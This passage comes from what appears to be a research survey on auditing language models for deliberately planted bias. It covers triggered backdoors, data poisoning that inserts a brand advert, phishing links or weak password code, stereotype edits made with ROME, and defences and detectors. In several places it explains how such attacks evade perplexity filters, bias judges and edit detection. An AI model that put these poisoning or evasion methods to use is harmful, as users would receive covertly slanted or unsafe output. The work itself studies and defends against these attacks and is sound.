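*CLIBE* (2024) reports a similar difficulty when the trigger is a sentence structure. The search's success depends heavily on which clean examples the auditor uses, and the phrases PICCOLO found typically changed too few labels to pass its threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the 45 out of 50 that Xue and colleagues report for an attack of the same design. The choice of examples and thresholds may explain the difference. If so, even the good results in the table could depend on the setup.

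Xue and colleagues then modified PICCOLO to search within each group separately. If the auditor chooses the right group, every example in the sample can respond to the trigger, and the calculation above gives 91% again. The modified detector classified 14 of 20 models correctly. That is an improvement, but random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time, so the test is too small to show how much the modification helps. The auditor also has to decide in advance which groups to examine. A model with two labels needs two searches per group, so checking ten groups takes 20. The groups must match the attacker's choice fairly closely, since a sample divided by gender would still mix comments about Jewish topics with others.

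### A gap that survives later training

Many people who download a model train it further on their own data, which might remove a planted gap. Luo and Shu (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias* with models that take both images and text. In their main experiment, LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters, diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. They poisoned 10% of the training data with a trigger that combined a pattern spread over the whole image with text added to the question. The trigger was meant to make the model answer "melanoma" for women, the target group. They then trained the model twice more on clean photographs of other parts of the body.

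| Stage | Ordinary images: women / men | Gap | Images with trigger: women / men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 83.9% / 75.6% | 8.4 points | 11.3% / 60.5% | 49.2 points |
| After two rounds of further training | 96.1% / 95.5% | 0.6 points | 62.3% / 93.2% | 30.9 points |

At release, the model was more accurate for women on ordinary images, so a routine fairness test would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the injected bias. Luo and Shu don't report results for an unpoisoned model at this stage. Two other attacks produced gaps of 8.3 and 9.3 points on ordinary images, so the gap may come from the data or from incomplete training.

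After further training, the gap on ordinary images nearly disappeared, and an auditor could easily conclude that the training had fixed the problem. But the percentages correspond to test groups of only 77 women and 133 men, which puts the margin of error on the ordinary gap at nearly 6 points either way. The measured gap of 0.6 points is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than it appears. The gap with the trigger is far larger than any such margin.

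Luo and Shu had to design the backdoor to persist. They optimised the trigger against simulated rounds of later training, and trained the model to represent triggered images of women very differently from all other images. When they adapted the method of Xue and colleagues to the same task, the gap fell from 55.7 points at release to 6.4 after both rounds. Further training on clean data therefore removes most of the effect of a simpler backdoor of this kind, even if nobody detects it.

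The results varied between models and datasets. On chest X-rays, where the target group was men, LLaVA's gap with the trigger fell from 22.7 to 14.4 points. For DeepSeek-VL, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the gap with the trigger on skin photographs rose from 12 points at release to about 70. DeepSeek-VL also had a gap of roughly 10 points on ordinary images after both rounds, which a fairness test could detect. Qwen2.5-VL never got much more than half of the ordinary skin images right, so users would have had reason to avoid it even without the bias.

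Luo and Shu also tried two defences, neither of which detects whether a model has a backdoor. One filters unusual examples out of the training data, and the other removes neurons. Removing 30% of neurons reduced the gap when the trigger was present from 14.6 to 5.7 points at the last stage. In another test, mixing old data into each new round of training made the gap larger. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the gaps for the other training methods in this test were 58 to 69 points, about twice those in the main results for the same model and dataset.

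Plots of the model's activations may be more useful for detection. Triggered images of women formed a tight cluster, away from ordinary images and from triggered images of men, and stayed separate through both rounds. But Luo and Shu could draw these plots only because they had triggered images. They did not test whether the activations on ordinary images contain any sign of the backdoor.

### Which tests would reveal each gap

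The backdoors in these experiments call for a test that varies both the group and the trigger. For a candidate word or phrase, the auditor measures each group's error rate with and without it, and calculates

(change in group 1's error rate) − (change in group 0's error rate)

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any gap the model already had. If the result is far from zero, the phrase affects the groups differently. If both changes are large but similar, the model may have a standard backdoor.

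| Experiment | Result of a routine test | Test that would reveal the planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Accuracy 5 to 12 points lower; gaps from 2 to 20 points | Overall accuracy, then error rates by group |
| Yavuz and Gursoy | Nearly normal accuracy; no comparison of groups | Reviews with "He is a powerful actor", and the same reviews with "She" |
| Xue and colleagues | Nearly normal accuracy and accuracy gap | The three trigger tokens added to comments from both groups |
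| Luo and Shu | A gap favouring women at release, almost none later | Both parts of the trigger added to images of women and men |

The film-review trigger is the easiest to discover, because it is an ordinary sentence and auditors often swap "he" and "she" anyway, but nobody is likely to guess the other triggers.

An auditor with the weights could search for a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary, which for RoBERTa is about 50,000 tokens. Xue and colleagues measured a gap of 21 points with a one-token trigger. If accuracy was, say, 60% for one group and 81% for the other, about 70 comments per group would be enough to detect the gap. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about 7 million classifications, which is feasible for a small model. The auditor would also have to retest the 2,500 or so harmless tokens that appeared suspicious by chance.

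There are about 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, so detectors cannot try every longer trigger and instead use gradients to narrow the search. Longer triggers also give an attacker a larger gap, 45.5 points with three tokens and 52.3 with five.

A platform that records its model's decisions can also look for the trigger after the attacker has used it. Reviewers can search the records for phrases that are common in one group's wrongly classified posts but rare elsewhere. This can reveal the bias only after it has caused some harm, and a trigger that appears in a handful of posts would still be hard to notice.

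### From classifiers to current generative models

Ordinary tests miss a triggered gap because their data lacks the trigger, and this applies to a model of any size. The measured gaps and detection rates are less certain to carry over to other models. BERT and RoBERTa have a little over 100 million parameters and can do only the task they were trained for. Llama 3 is a generative model, but Xue and colleagues trained only a classifier on top of it and left the rest unchanged. Luo and Shu used models that produce text, but scored them on questions with fixed answers. Both papers list open-ended text as untested.

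How much poisoned data a large model would need is also unknown. In the toxic-comment experiment, even 1% meant about 1,800 comments. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments taught a behaviour that did not depend on groups.

Some evidence suggests that trigger search becomes less reliable on newer models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applied PICCOLO to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and to two versions of Flan-T5, another text-generating model. PICCOLO never scored above 6 out of 30 for recovering the planted trigger, and it often scored zero. These scores come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and they are not detection rates, because a detector may flag a poisoned model without finding its exact trigger. The tasks were still classification, and the triggers were not limited to one group.

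Trigger search is also harder when the model outputs free text, because there is no short list of labels to try. The auditor would have to guess the biased output, such as a hostile description of a group, as well as the trigger and the group.

Auditors can avoid part of this problem when a generative model makes decisions about people. For example, they can ask it whether an applicant should get an interview and have it answer only "yes" or "no". They can then count the outcomes for each group and search for text that changes one group's results. The rest of the prompt should still resemble the employer's own.

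## Experiments with slanted content in generated text

Researchers have to decide what makes an answer slanted before they can measure slant in free text. This is easy for advertisements. Chaudhari and colleagues trained models to promote Gibble, a brand they invented, and then searched 500 test answers for the name. A second model discarded answers that mentioned Gibble only because the question did.

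### Advertisements in a single task

In their main experiment, the teacher was the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and the student was the 2-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned the teacher on 10,000 examples of 20 tasks. The teacher then answered 5,000 questions from ten other tasks, and the student trained on those answers.

The targeted version of the attack is meant to make the models advertise Gibble only when they summarise product reviews. It used 25 poisoned examples and produced the rates of 69.4% for the teacher and 76.9% for the student. Neither model mentioned Gibble in any other task tested, even closely related ones such as summarising film reviews. Both also did about as well as clean models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

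The teacher's data probably contained little to counteract the 25 poisoned examples. The teacher's tasks and the student's did not overlap, and the attack targeted one of the student's, so these were apparently the only examples of that exact task in the teacher's data. They might have had less effect among hundreds of unpoisoned review summaries.

An auditor would have trouble finding the targeted task but could then detect the advertisements easily. Chaudhari and colleagues drew their data from a collection of 1,616 tasks, so an auditor who tried 100 of them at random would have a 6% chance of including the target. Once the auditor found it, three summaries from the teacher would give a 97% chance of seeing at least one advertisement.

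They also tested five other slants, with Gemma 2 as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the student. The advertisement figures in this table come from the same two models.

| Slant | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in summaries of product reviews | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Phishing link in summaries of product reviews | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Children's poems set in the United States, whatever the title | 76.0% | 89.0% |
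| Meat dish recommended in summaries of recipe reviews | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Password code with a line meant to make passwords predictable | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Code that imports an unverified library | 58.0% | 77.0% |

Clean models gave such answers at most 0.3% of the time. The team used poems and meat dishes as stand-ins for political slants, which their organisation's rules did not allow them to test. Neither stand-in has a fixed word to search for, so the team needed another language model to recognise them.

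### How distillation spreads a slant

The student's rate was 7.5 points higher than the teacher's in the main experiment. This difference was no larger than the variation between runs, but the student's rate was also higher in the other three pairings of models. One possible reason is that the student saw far more slanted examples. It trained on about 500 of the teacher's review summaries, and at a rate of 69.4%, nearly 350 of them would have contained an advertisement, compared with the 25 that the teacher saw.

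In the untargeted version, the attacker wants advertisements everywhere and spreads 50 poisoned examples over several tasks. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.2% of answers on the student's tasks, but in only 5.6% of answers on 50 tasks that neither model had trained on. The student's rates were 73.6% and 33.4%.

This makes the student easier to audit. An auditor who asks questions from random unfamiliar tasks needs about 52 answers from the teacher for a 95% chance of seeing an advertisement, but only eight from the student. Training an inexpensive student on a suspect model's answers might therefore help auditors notice a faint slant, although Chaudhari and colleagues did not try this. This method would not help with the targeted version unless the student's training questions included the target task.

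### Five checks on the poisoned examples

Chaudhari and colleagues then ran five existing checks on the poisoned advertisements, as a developer might do with data from a vendor. The checks covered training examples and answers, but not the trained model's internals.

| Check | What it measures | Poisoned answers | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How hard the text is for a language model to predict | 7.8 on average | 14.1 on average |
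| Toxicity | Hateful or offensive language | 0% | 0% |
| Regard | Negative or positive language about demographic groups | 32.9% negative, 19.0% positive | 61.4% negative, 3.1% positive |
| HONEST | Hurtful words from a list | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| General judge | Bias of any kind, scored from 1 to 10 by a language model | Low scores | Low scores with an indistinguishable distribution |

For a text of T words, perplexity is

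exp( −(1/T) × sum of log P(word | preceding words) )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Filters that remove high-perplexity text catch gibberish and odd trigger words, which are hard to predict, but they can miss a fluent advertisement. The comparison also favoured the attacker, because Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was used both to write the poisoned answers and to measure their perplexity, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to text in its own style. A developer could look for unusually low perplexity instead, but this would also flag unpoisoned answers written by a model, which are now common in fine-tuning data.

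The toxicity score comes from a classifier trained on hate speech. An advertisement for a photo service contains no hate speech, so the score was correct but irrelevant to this slant. HONEST has the same limitation because it measures hurtful completions of sentences about people, and its two scores differ by only 0.002.

Regard is the only one of the three bias detectors that showed a large difference, and it scored the poisoned answers as less negative than the clean ones. Its developers designed it for statements about groups defined by gender, race or sexual orientation, whereas these answers summarise product reviews. An accurate summary of a complaint sounds negative, and a cheerful sentence about Gibble at the end makes it sound less negative. A developer who discarded negative answers would therefore keep more of the poisoned ones. Somebody with clean answers to the same questions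 could notice the shift of 28.5 points, but they could also find the brand by comparing the two sets of answers directly.

The general judge, Qwen2 with 32 billion parameters, had a task closer to the actual problem, but the attacker had already revised the poisoned answers to seem less biased. A smaller Qwen2 model scored each answer for bias, and the writing model revised it to lower the score. After ten rounds, the average was 1.6 out of 10. The experiment therefore shows how a judge performs on text optimised against a similar judge. Even advertisements written in a single attempt averaged only 2.8, so this sort of scale gives little weight to product promotion.

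The score also leaves out useful information. In one example from Chaudhari and colleagues, the smaller model wrote in its explanation that a recommendation of "Gibble Photos" feels somewhat promotional, but it gave a score of 2 out of 10. A developer who collected the explanations and counted the brand names in them might have found the attack. An invented name would stand out in such a count, but promotion of a popular real brand would be harder to tell from ordinary mentions.

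Another weakness of the comparison is that the clean examples came from other tasks, including summarizing news and identifying hateful phrases, so differences between the tasks could have hidden a small effect of the advertisement. Scoring honest and poisoned summaries of the same reviews would have tested the judge more fairly.

### Hostile and favourable tone

A slant in tone is harder to define than an advertisement, because an honest answer about a politician may also be critical. Das and colleagues ran over 1,000 evaluations of their slants about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. The unaltered Llama 2 scored 0.13 on their negativity scale from 0 to 1.

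Two of the five methods tested use trigger words. CBA requires a combination of words, while EmbedX associates individual words with the slant. The other three methods use the topic as the trigger. VPI fine-tunes the model on slanted answers from GPT-4, SFT fine-tunes it on slanted answers from Llama 2 itself, and DPO trains it to prefer a slanted answer to its usual one. The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 5% to 100%.

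The table gives averages for the negative slants before and after two defences, CROW and CleanGen. MMLU accuracy shows whether the model is still useful. For the unaltered model, it was 46%.

| Method | Negativity: planted | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU: planted | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA (word combination) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 44% | 40% | 46% |
| EmbedX (single words) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 43% | 38% | 45% |
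| VPI (topic) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| SFT (topic) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| DPO (topic) | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 36% | 29% | 46% |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective for negative slants. Much of that advantage comes from VPI, and they suspect that its training answers were better because a more capable model wrote them. SFT, which used Llama 2's own answers, was no stronger on average than the methods with trigger words. Its effect depended heavily on how much of the data was poisoned. For OpenAI, negativity was 0.15 at 5% and 0.58 at 100%.

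The strongest slant, 0.61, came from a DPO model whose output attacked Biden. That model scored 21% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Users would have rejected it for its poor accuracy before asking it about politics. VPI is a more realistic danger because the models it produced were as accurate as the original.

These scores cover only prompts with the trigger. When every training example contains the trigger words, the model has no examples without them from which to learn that the words matter. Some of the word-triggered models may therefore have been hostile about the topic even without the words, which would make the slant much easier to find.

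Training the model toward a positive slant had little effect, and DPO often made it slightly more negative than before. Das and colleagues attribute this partly to Llama 2's already positive tone. The model also assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which made them harder to learn.

A third reason may be the scale, which assigns 0 to any answer without negativity, so a neutral answer and an enthusiastic one can get the same score. A favourable slant could lower the average by 0.13 at most. To detect propaganda in favour of a company, an auditor needs a scale that runs from hostility through neutrality to promotion.

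### Two defences that remove a slant

CROW and CleanGen are removal methods that a user applies to a model as a precaution, and neither determines whether the model had a backdoor. They succeed if the model's answers improve, whereas an audit has to distinguish biased models from unbiased ones.

CROW works on the model's own activations. A language model processes each word through a series of layers, and in a clean model the activations usually change only a little from one layer to the next. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed larger jumps when a backdoored model read its trigger. They measure the inconsistency at each layer as

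average over words of [ 1 − cos(activation at this layer, activation at the previous layer) ]

where cos is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. CROW does not need to know the trigger. It slightly alters the vectors of ordinary input words in whatever direction increases this inconsistency, then fine-tunes the model to keep it low. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

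Min and colleagues reported much better results for CROW than Das and colleagues later did. In the earlier study, CROW cut the success rate of a word trigger that changed the tone of Llama 2's answers from 65% to 0.5%. It also cut VPI's success rate from 13.8% to zero, whereas VPI's average negativity stayed about the same in the later study. But Min and colleagues poisoned less than 1% of the training data, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 clean examples also cut VPI's success rate to zero. They therefore tested CROW on a much weaker version of that backdoor. The two studies also used different measures, as Min and colleagues counted answers with the intended tone and Das and colleagues averaged the answers' negativity.

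CROW's assumption may also fit poorly when the trigger is a topic. An odd word can cause a sudden change inside the model, but a question about Biden is ordinary text, and its effect may be spread over the whole prompt. Das and colleagues had expected topic-triggered backdoors to be harder to remove for this reason.

CROW also had side effects in Das and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on MMLU fell to between 29% and 40%. One model trained to be positive about abortion went from a negativity of 0.15 to 0.36, which they describe as over-correction. The same model scored only 26% on MMLU afterwards, so the treatment may just have damaged it. Min and colleagues reported no such loss, but they measured helpfulness on conversational questions instead of accuracy.

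CleanGen checks each word that the suspect model proposes against a trusted reference model by computing

suspicion score = P(word) in the suspect model / P(word) in the reference model

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the word and uses the reference model's choice. Suppose that, in a summary, the suspect model gives "Gibble" a probability of 40% and the reference model gives it 0.1%. The score is 400, so CleanGen replaces the brand name. If the suspect model gives "controversial" 30% and the reference model gives it 5%, the score is only 6 and the word stays. In principle, a summary could be quite unfair using only words with scores this low.

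CleanGen worked well against tone attacks, reducing average negativity to 0.13 or 0.14 for each of the five methods while preserving MMLU accuracy. A smaller test on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with only CBA and SFT, gave similar results. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported in *CleanGen* that the defense reduced the success rate of one tone attack from 35% to 2% and of a brand-promotion attack from 20% to zero.

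Das and colleagues used the exact original of their backdoored models as the reference model, which is the best possible case for the defence. A user who has a clean original and needs nothing more could just use it. CleanGen is more useful when the suspect model has a skill that the reference lacks. Li and colleagues designed it to work with a less capable reference, which may even have its own backdoor if that backdoor comes from a different attacker.

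Running CleanGen requires two models in memory, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computing overhead. The delay for users is smaller because the reference model can check several tokens at once. Li and colleagues measured an average generation time per token of 1.3 times the normal.

An auditor could use CleanGen as a detector by recording the words it replaces. If CleanGen kept removing the same brand name from review summaries, or hostile adjectives from answers about one politician, the auditor would know what to investigate. Chaudhari and colleagues found a related signal in token probabilities: "Gibble" was often among the 64 most probable next tokens in their poisoned model but was never a likely candidate in the clean model. An auditor who can see the probabilities could find the name this way even when it doesn't appear in the answer.

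Such a detector would need its own tests for false alarms. Li and colleagues report that CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in answers to prompts without a trigger, but even a few per cent would give an auditor many harmless words to examine. A model fine-tuned for medicine or law without injected bias would also assign higher probabilities to its field's technical terms. To set a threshold, researchers would have to run the method on many models fine-tuned without injected bias and count the false alarms. A detector that compared the two models' activations instead of their word probabilities would need the same tests.

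### Rules for what an answer may contain

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest giving the judge a separate set of rules for each task instead of a general instruction to look for bias. A rule for product reviews could forbid recommending other products, and one for code could allow only libraries from an approved list. The judge would flag violations for a person to review. They did not test this, but their six slants show where it might work.

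| Slant | Rule that would catch it | Could a developer write the rule without knowing the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in a summary | Add nothing that is not in the review | Yes |
| Phishing link in a summary | The same rule | Yes |
| Meat dish in a summary | The same rule | Yes |
| Unverified library | Use only approved libraries | Yes |
| Predictable passwords | Use an approved method to generate random passwords | Yes, with security expertise |
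| Poems set in the United States | Mention no American place unless the title does | Unlikely |

The rule for summaries is useful because it defines what an answer may contain, so the developer doesn't have to imagine every possible advertisement. Translation and data extraction allow similar rules. A poem needs some freedom to add things, and a poem set in Hawaii is acceptable. The slant is visible only across many poems, so a judge that scores them one at a time will miss it even with good instructions. Counting the settings of 100 poems would easily expose the slant, but only if someone thought to check the settings.

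False alarms are manageable if the dataset is small. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the 25 poisoned examples and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,975. It would flag about 220 examples, including 22 or 23 poisoned ones. One person could read them all and would soon notice that the same brand kept appearing. With millions of examples, the same error rate would produce tens of thousands of false alarms.

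Specialised detectors follow the same principle. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,303 answers from two commercial chatbots, where GPT-4 inserted advertisements into 6,401 of the answers. In a later competition on an updated dataset, the most effective detectors were small language models trained to recognise such advertisements. These detectors are more promising than a toxicity classifier for finding Gibble, but they would not help detect a biased answer about abortion. Their training data is also artificial, because there appears to be no public collection of real advertisements written by language models.

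Knowing the slant in advance is not always enough to detect it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a judge exactly which slant to look for, but it flagged under 6% of their slanted training examples. It caught all of the poisoned examples in comparison datasets where the problem was easier to recognise.

A suitable rule is hard to write for the political slants that Das and colleagues studied. "Do not criticise Joe Biden" would forbid honest answers, and "be balanced" leaves the judge to decide what balance means. An auditor can instead compare the model's stance with that of other models, but a difference may come from ordinary training choices.

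## Experiments that edit or locate bias in the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can inject a bias by editing them, without preparing a poisoned dataset. A knowledge edit is a small change to the weights that is meant to alter one association without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. Developers use edits to update facts, for example to replace Olaf Scholz with Friedrich Merz as chancellor of Germany. Huynh and Hardouin used one to insert the false claim about Yuri Gagarin.

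A widely used method called ROME changes a single matrix W in one layer of the model:

W′ = W + u vᵀ

Here v is a vector matched to the subject of the fact, and u is the vector the layer must add to its output to produce the new answer. For an input with vector x, the output changes by u × (v · x). The output should therefore change very little when the input is unrelated to the subject, but it will also change for other inputs whose vectors partly overlap with v.

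### Injecting one biased sentence

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) edited stereotypes into language models as if they were facts. For the sentence "Poor performer in math is female", they changed the poor performer's gender from "unknown" to "female", then told the model that a girl and a boy had joined a math class and asked for the poor performer's gender. They used 25 sentences about gender and 27 about race. The table shows how often five models gave the stereotyped answer before and after a ROME edit.

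| Model | Gender, direct question | Gender, reworded | Race, direct question | Race, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 44% → 92% | 52% → 72% | 15% → 100% | 30% → 93% |
| Mistral v0.1, 7B | 12% → 88% | 12% → 24% | 22% → 96% | 19% → 96% |
| Mistral v0.2, 7B | 20% → 92% | 8% → 44% | 30% → 82% | 22% → 85% |
| Alpaca, 7B | 76% → 96% | 52% → 84% | 59% → 89% | 74% → 85% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 20% → 96% | 0% → 24% | 22% → 96% | 19% → 89% |

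The edits nearly always worked on the direct question, but some gender edits had much less effect when the wording changed. Chen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a single layer, which raised the rate for gender to 100% in Vicuna but only to 28% in Mistral v0.2. Their third method, in-context editing, puts the sentence in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so a downloaded copy of the model would not contain the bias.

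Chen and colleagues then used BBQ to test whether inserting one sentence made the model more biased in general. BBQ is a set of questions about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability in which the text does not give the answer. One question mentions a man and a woman who were late and asks for the gender of the secretary. The bias score is the percentage of answers that name a group instead of "unknown". When the researchers used ROME to insert a sentence about gender into Llama 3, the average score rose for gender and for most other categories, including race and religion. They call this a catastrophic effect on overall fairness.

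However, the score doesn't distinguish answers that fit a stereotype from answers that contradict it, because "male" and "female" both count as biased. Each edit also replaced "unknown" with a group, so the models may just have become less likely to answer "unknown". That would still be harmful, since the models would be guessing people's characteristics, but it would not mean that a stereotype about women had spread to race.

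The effect also depended heavily on the sentence. Each average covers five sentences, and after fine-tuning on sentences about gender, Llama 3's race score had a standard deviation of 21.8 points. The published deviations are consistent with a test of about 25 questions per category, where one answer would change the score by 4 points.

Injecting a bias into Llama 3 with ROME hardly changed the model's general ability. Its accuracy went from 62.4% to 62.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 85.0% to 85.4% on a test of logical inference. Edits that corrected false information had similarly small effects. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary users would struggle to tell an edited model from an unedited one, or a malicious edit from a well-meant one.

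This conclusion applies to general benchmarks, but the same experiments show that bias questions can reveal a change if the auditor can also ask the original model the same questions. Without that comparison, a high score is weak evidence of an edit, since the unedited Alpaca model already gave the stereotyped answer to 76% of the direct gender questions.

### Detecting an edit from activations or weights

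Researchers have since found traces of edits inside models, although they have mostly tested edits to facts rather than stereotypes. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a classifier to detect edited facts from a model's last-layer activations and its probabilities for the next word, using 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The same classifier did no better than chance when trained on the unedited model's responses to those facts, so it could not have been relying on the choice of facts alone.

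An auditor needs a list of suspect facts to use such a classifier. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, consider this requirement highly impractical. It may be less of a problem for stereotypes, because bias benchmarks already list many common ones. Chen and colleagues, for example, took their sentences from one such benchmark, BBQ.

Youssef and colleagues work from the weights, so they don't need the list. Their method, EditScope, trains part of the model to output the new answer when someone inserts an edited matrix, with no question in the prompt. After training on 600 edited matrices, it recovered the answer from 96% of new ROME edits for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5. For types of fact not in the training data, the figures were 91% and 87%. All the training edits were made to the original model. An auditor without the original would have to make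 them on the suspect model, which may already contain an edit.

They also detect edits by splitting the matrix into simple parts, ordered by strength. A ROME edit is one such part and tends to be strong, so removing the strongest parts often removes the edit. In Llama 3, removing the top 15 restored the original next word in 80% of cases, and the model still gave the edited answer in only 6%. In Qwen2.5, the method restored the original word in at most 63% of cases.

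This gives the auditor a test that needs neither the original matrix nor a suspect fact. The auditor removes between 0 and 15 parts, has the model continue 100 unrelated passages each time, and counts the different continuations. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage when its matrix had been edited and 1.37 when it hadn't. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. An auditor would still need a threshold and a false alarm rate, as with CleanGen's word replacements.

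Edits made with the same method also share a structure. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. They trained this "mask" on 3,000 edits and tested it on others. Removing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of the new cases, depending on the model and editing method, so the original knowledge had evidently survived. Their analysis suggests that the edit produces an exaggerated signal, which then receives too much attention in later layers.

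An auditor might look for this exaggeration in the model's answers. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability was 4.5% for an original fact and 87% for a fact inserted by ROME. In Llama 3.2, a newer model, the figures were 0.002% and 0.02%, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Holmov and colleagues suggest that their findings could help with detection. But training the mask requires the original model, and an auditor who has it can subtract its weights from those of the edited model. After a single ROME edit, only one weight matrix will differ. An attacker could hide this by fine-tuning the whole model slightly after the edit.

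### Edits that cause bias by accident

Even a reliable edit detector would not show that somebody meant to inject a bias. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) studied edits to ordinary biographical facts, such as a person's birthplace, citizenship, gender or field of work. They built a dataset of 3,516 edits and applied three editing methods to GPT-J. One of these, MEMIT, is related to ROME and can insert many facts at once. They also tested MEMIT on two Llama 2 and two Mistral models.

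Changing one fact about a person often damaged the model's knowledge of another fact about them. Before any edit, GPT-J gave the correct field of work for 24% of the people whose gender was to be edited. That fell to 17% after fine-tuning, 7% after MEMIT and 2% after MEND, which uses a second network to calculate the edit. In Llama 2 and both Mistral models, MEMIT reduced the same accuracy by 31 to 33 percentage points.

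Edits also affected the models' confidence in facts about other people, and affected some groups more than others. In Mistral-instruct, confidence in correct facts fell for a third of the 30 combinations of racial group and type of fact. Across the models, Black, East Asian and Jewish people were the most affected. An auditor comparing groups before and after such an edit could find a new, unintended gap.

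The clearest changes appeared in free text. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J had written before and after a MEMIT edit. On a scale where zero means no change, sexism rose by 0.51 after edits to gender, and xenophobia by 0.17 after edits to citizenship. After one edit, the model described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat". Edits to a person's field of work caused no significant increase in any of the seven flaws the annotators checked, so editing alone does not explain these increases. But most gender edits changed men to women, and most citizenship edits replaced a European country with one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa, so the study can't show whether edits in the other direction would be as harmful.

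These results make it risky to infer intent from a shift in bias. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 edited models contain an injected bias and a test detects nine of them. If the other 990 models were edited honestly but a fifth of them also shift enough to fail the test, the test will flag 198 models with no injected bias. Only about 4% of the flagged models would then contain one.

Recovering the content of the edit might not help either, because the injected stereotype about math and the correction of one person's record can both be edits to "gender" with the answer "female". EditScope recovers the answer, and Youssef and colleagues have a further method for identifying the type of fact, but an auditor would still have to find out whom or what the edit was about to tell the two apart.

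### Finding the weights behind a stereotype

Other researchers start with a known bias and look for the weights that produce it. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of BERT on Wikipedia sentences. They trained one copy on sentences that matched gender stereotypes, such as those linking women with childcare and men with programming, and the other on the same sentences with the gender words swapped.

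They then pruned each copy by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. The two pruned models kept almost the same weights, differing in less than 0.5% of positions, mostly in the last layers. In a model with 110 million weights, 0.5% is about 550,000, which is too many to inspect one by one.

To test whether these weights mattered, Lutz and colleagues changed them in one model using the values from the other:

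new weight = target weight + α × (reference weight − target weight)

With α = 1, the target model takes on the reference model's weights at the selected positions, and with α = 2 those weights move twice as far in the same direction. Nearly all the edits moved the bias scores in the expected direction. On WEAT, which measures how closely a model associates gender words with art and science, α = 2 removed the bias completely. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little or no effect. Most edits barely affected the model's general language ability.

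The choice of score made a large difference here too. WEAT clearly separated the two full models, at 0.93 and −0.75, but it tests many of the word pairs used in training. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence, with 50 as neutral, and the two models scored 61.0 and 58.9. An auditor using only StereoSet would conclude that both models were mildly stereotyped, although one had been trained in the opposite direction.

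Matched training data also made the weights easier to find, because the two datasets differed only in the swapped words. A suspect model and its original will usually differ in many other ways. Lutz and colleagues tested a case closer to this by using a neutral model trained on separate Wikipedia text. They could still control bias by comparing the neutral model with the stereotyped one, but results were mixed when they compared it with the anti-stereotyped one. They studied only one architecture and one type of bias, and the repeated pruning and retraining would take a lot of computation for a large model.

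### Neurons linked to social bias

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, looked for individual neurons, which are single units inside a layer. They gave BERT-type models sentences such as "The Gender of this lonely person is [MASK]" and compared the probabilities of "female" and "male" in the blank. For a neuron with activation w, they calculated

score = w × ∫₀¹ ( ∂ | P(group 1) − P(group 2) | / ∂w, evaluated at αw ) dα

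The method scores each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the gap between the two groups. A neuron counts as a "social bias neuron" if its score is at least a fifth of the highest score in the model.

In BERT, this identified an average of 14.6 neurons for ethnicity and 1.1 for gender, or about 0.04% and 0.003% of the 36,864 neurons of this type in the base version. Setting the activations of the selected neurons to zero brought the StereoSet score closer to 50, and the model still preferred meaningful sentences to nonsensical ones almost as often as before.

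| Model | StereoSet score | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9 → 52.8 | 87.3 → 86.6 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5 → 57.4 | 91.7 → 91.4 |
| FairBERTa | 58.6 → 53.4 | 91.9 → 91.1 |

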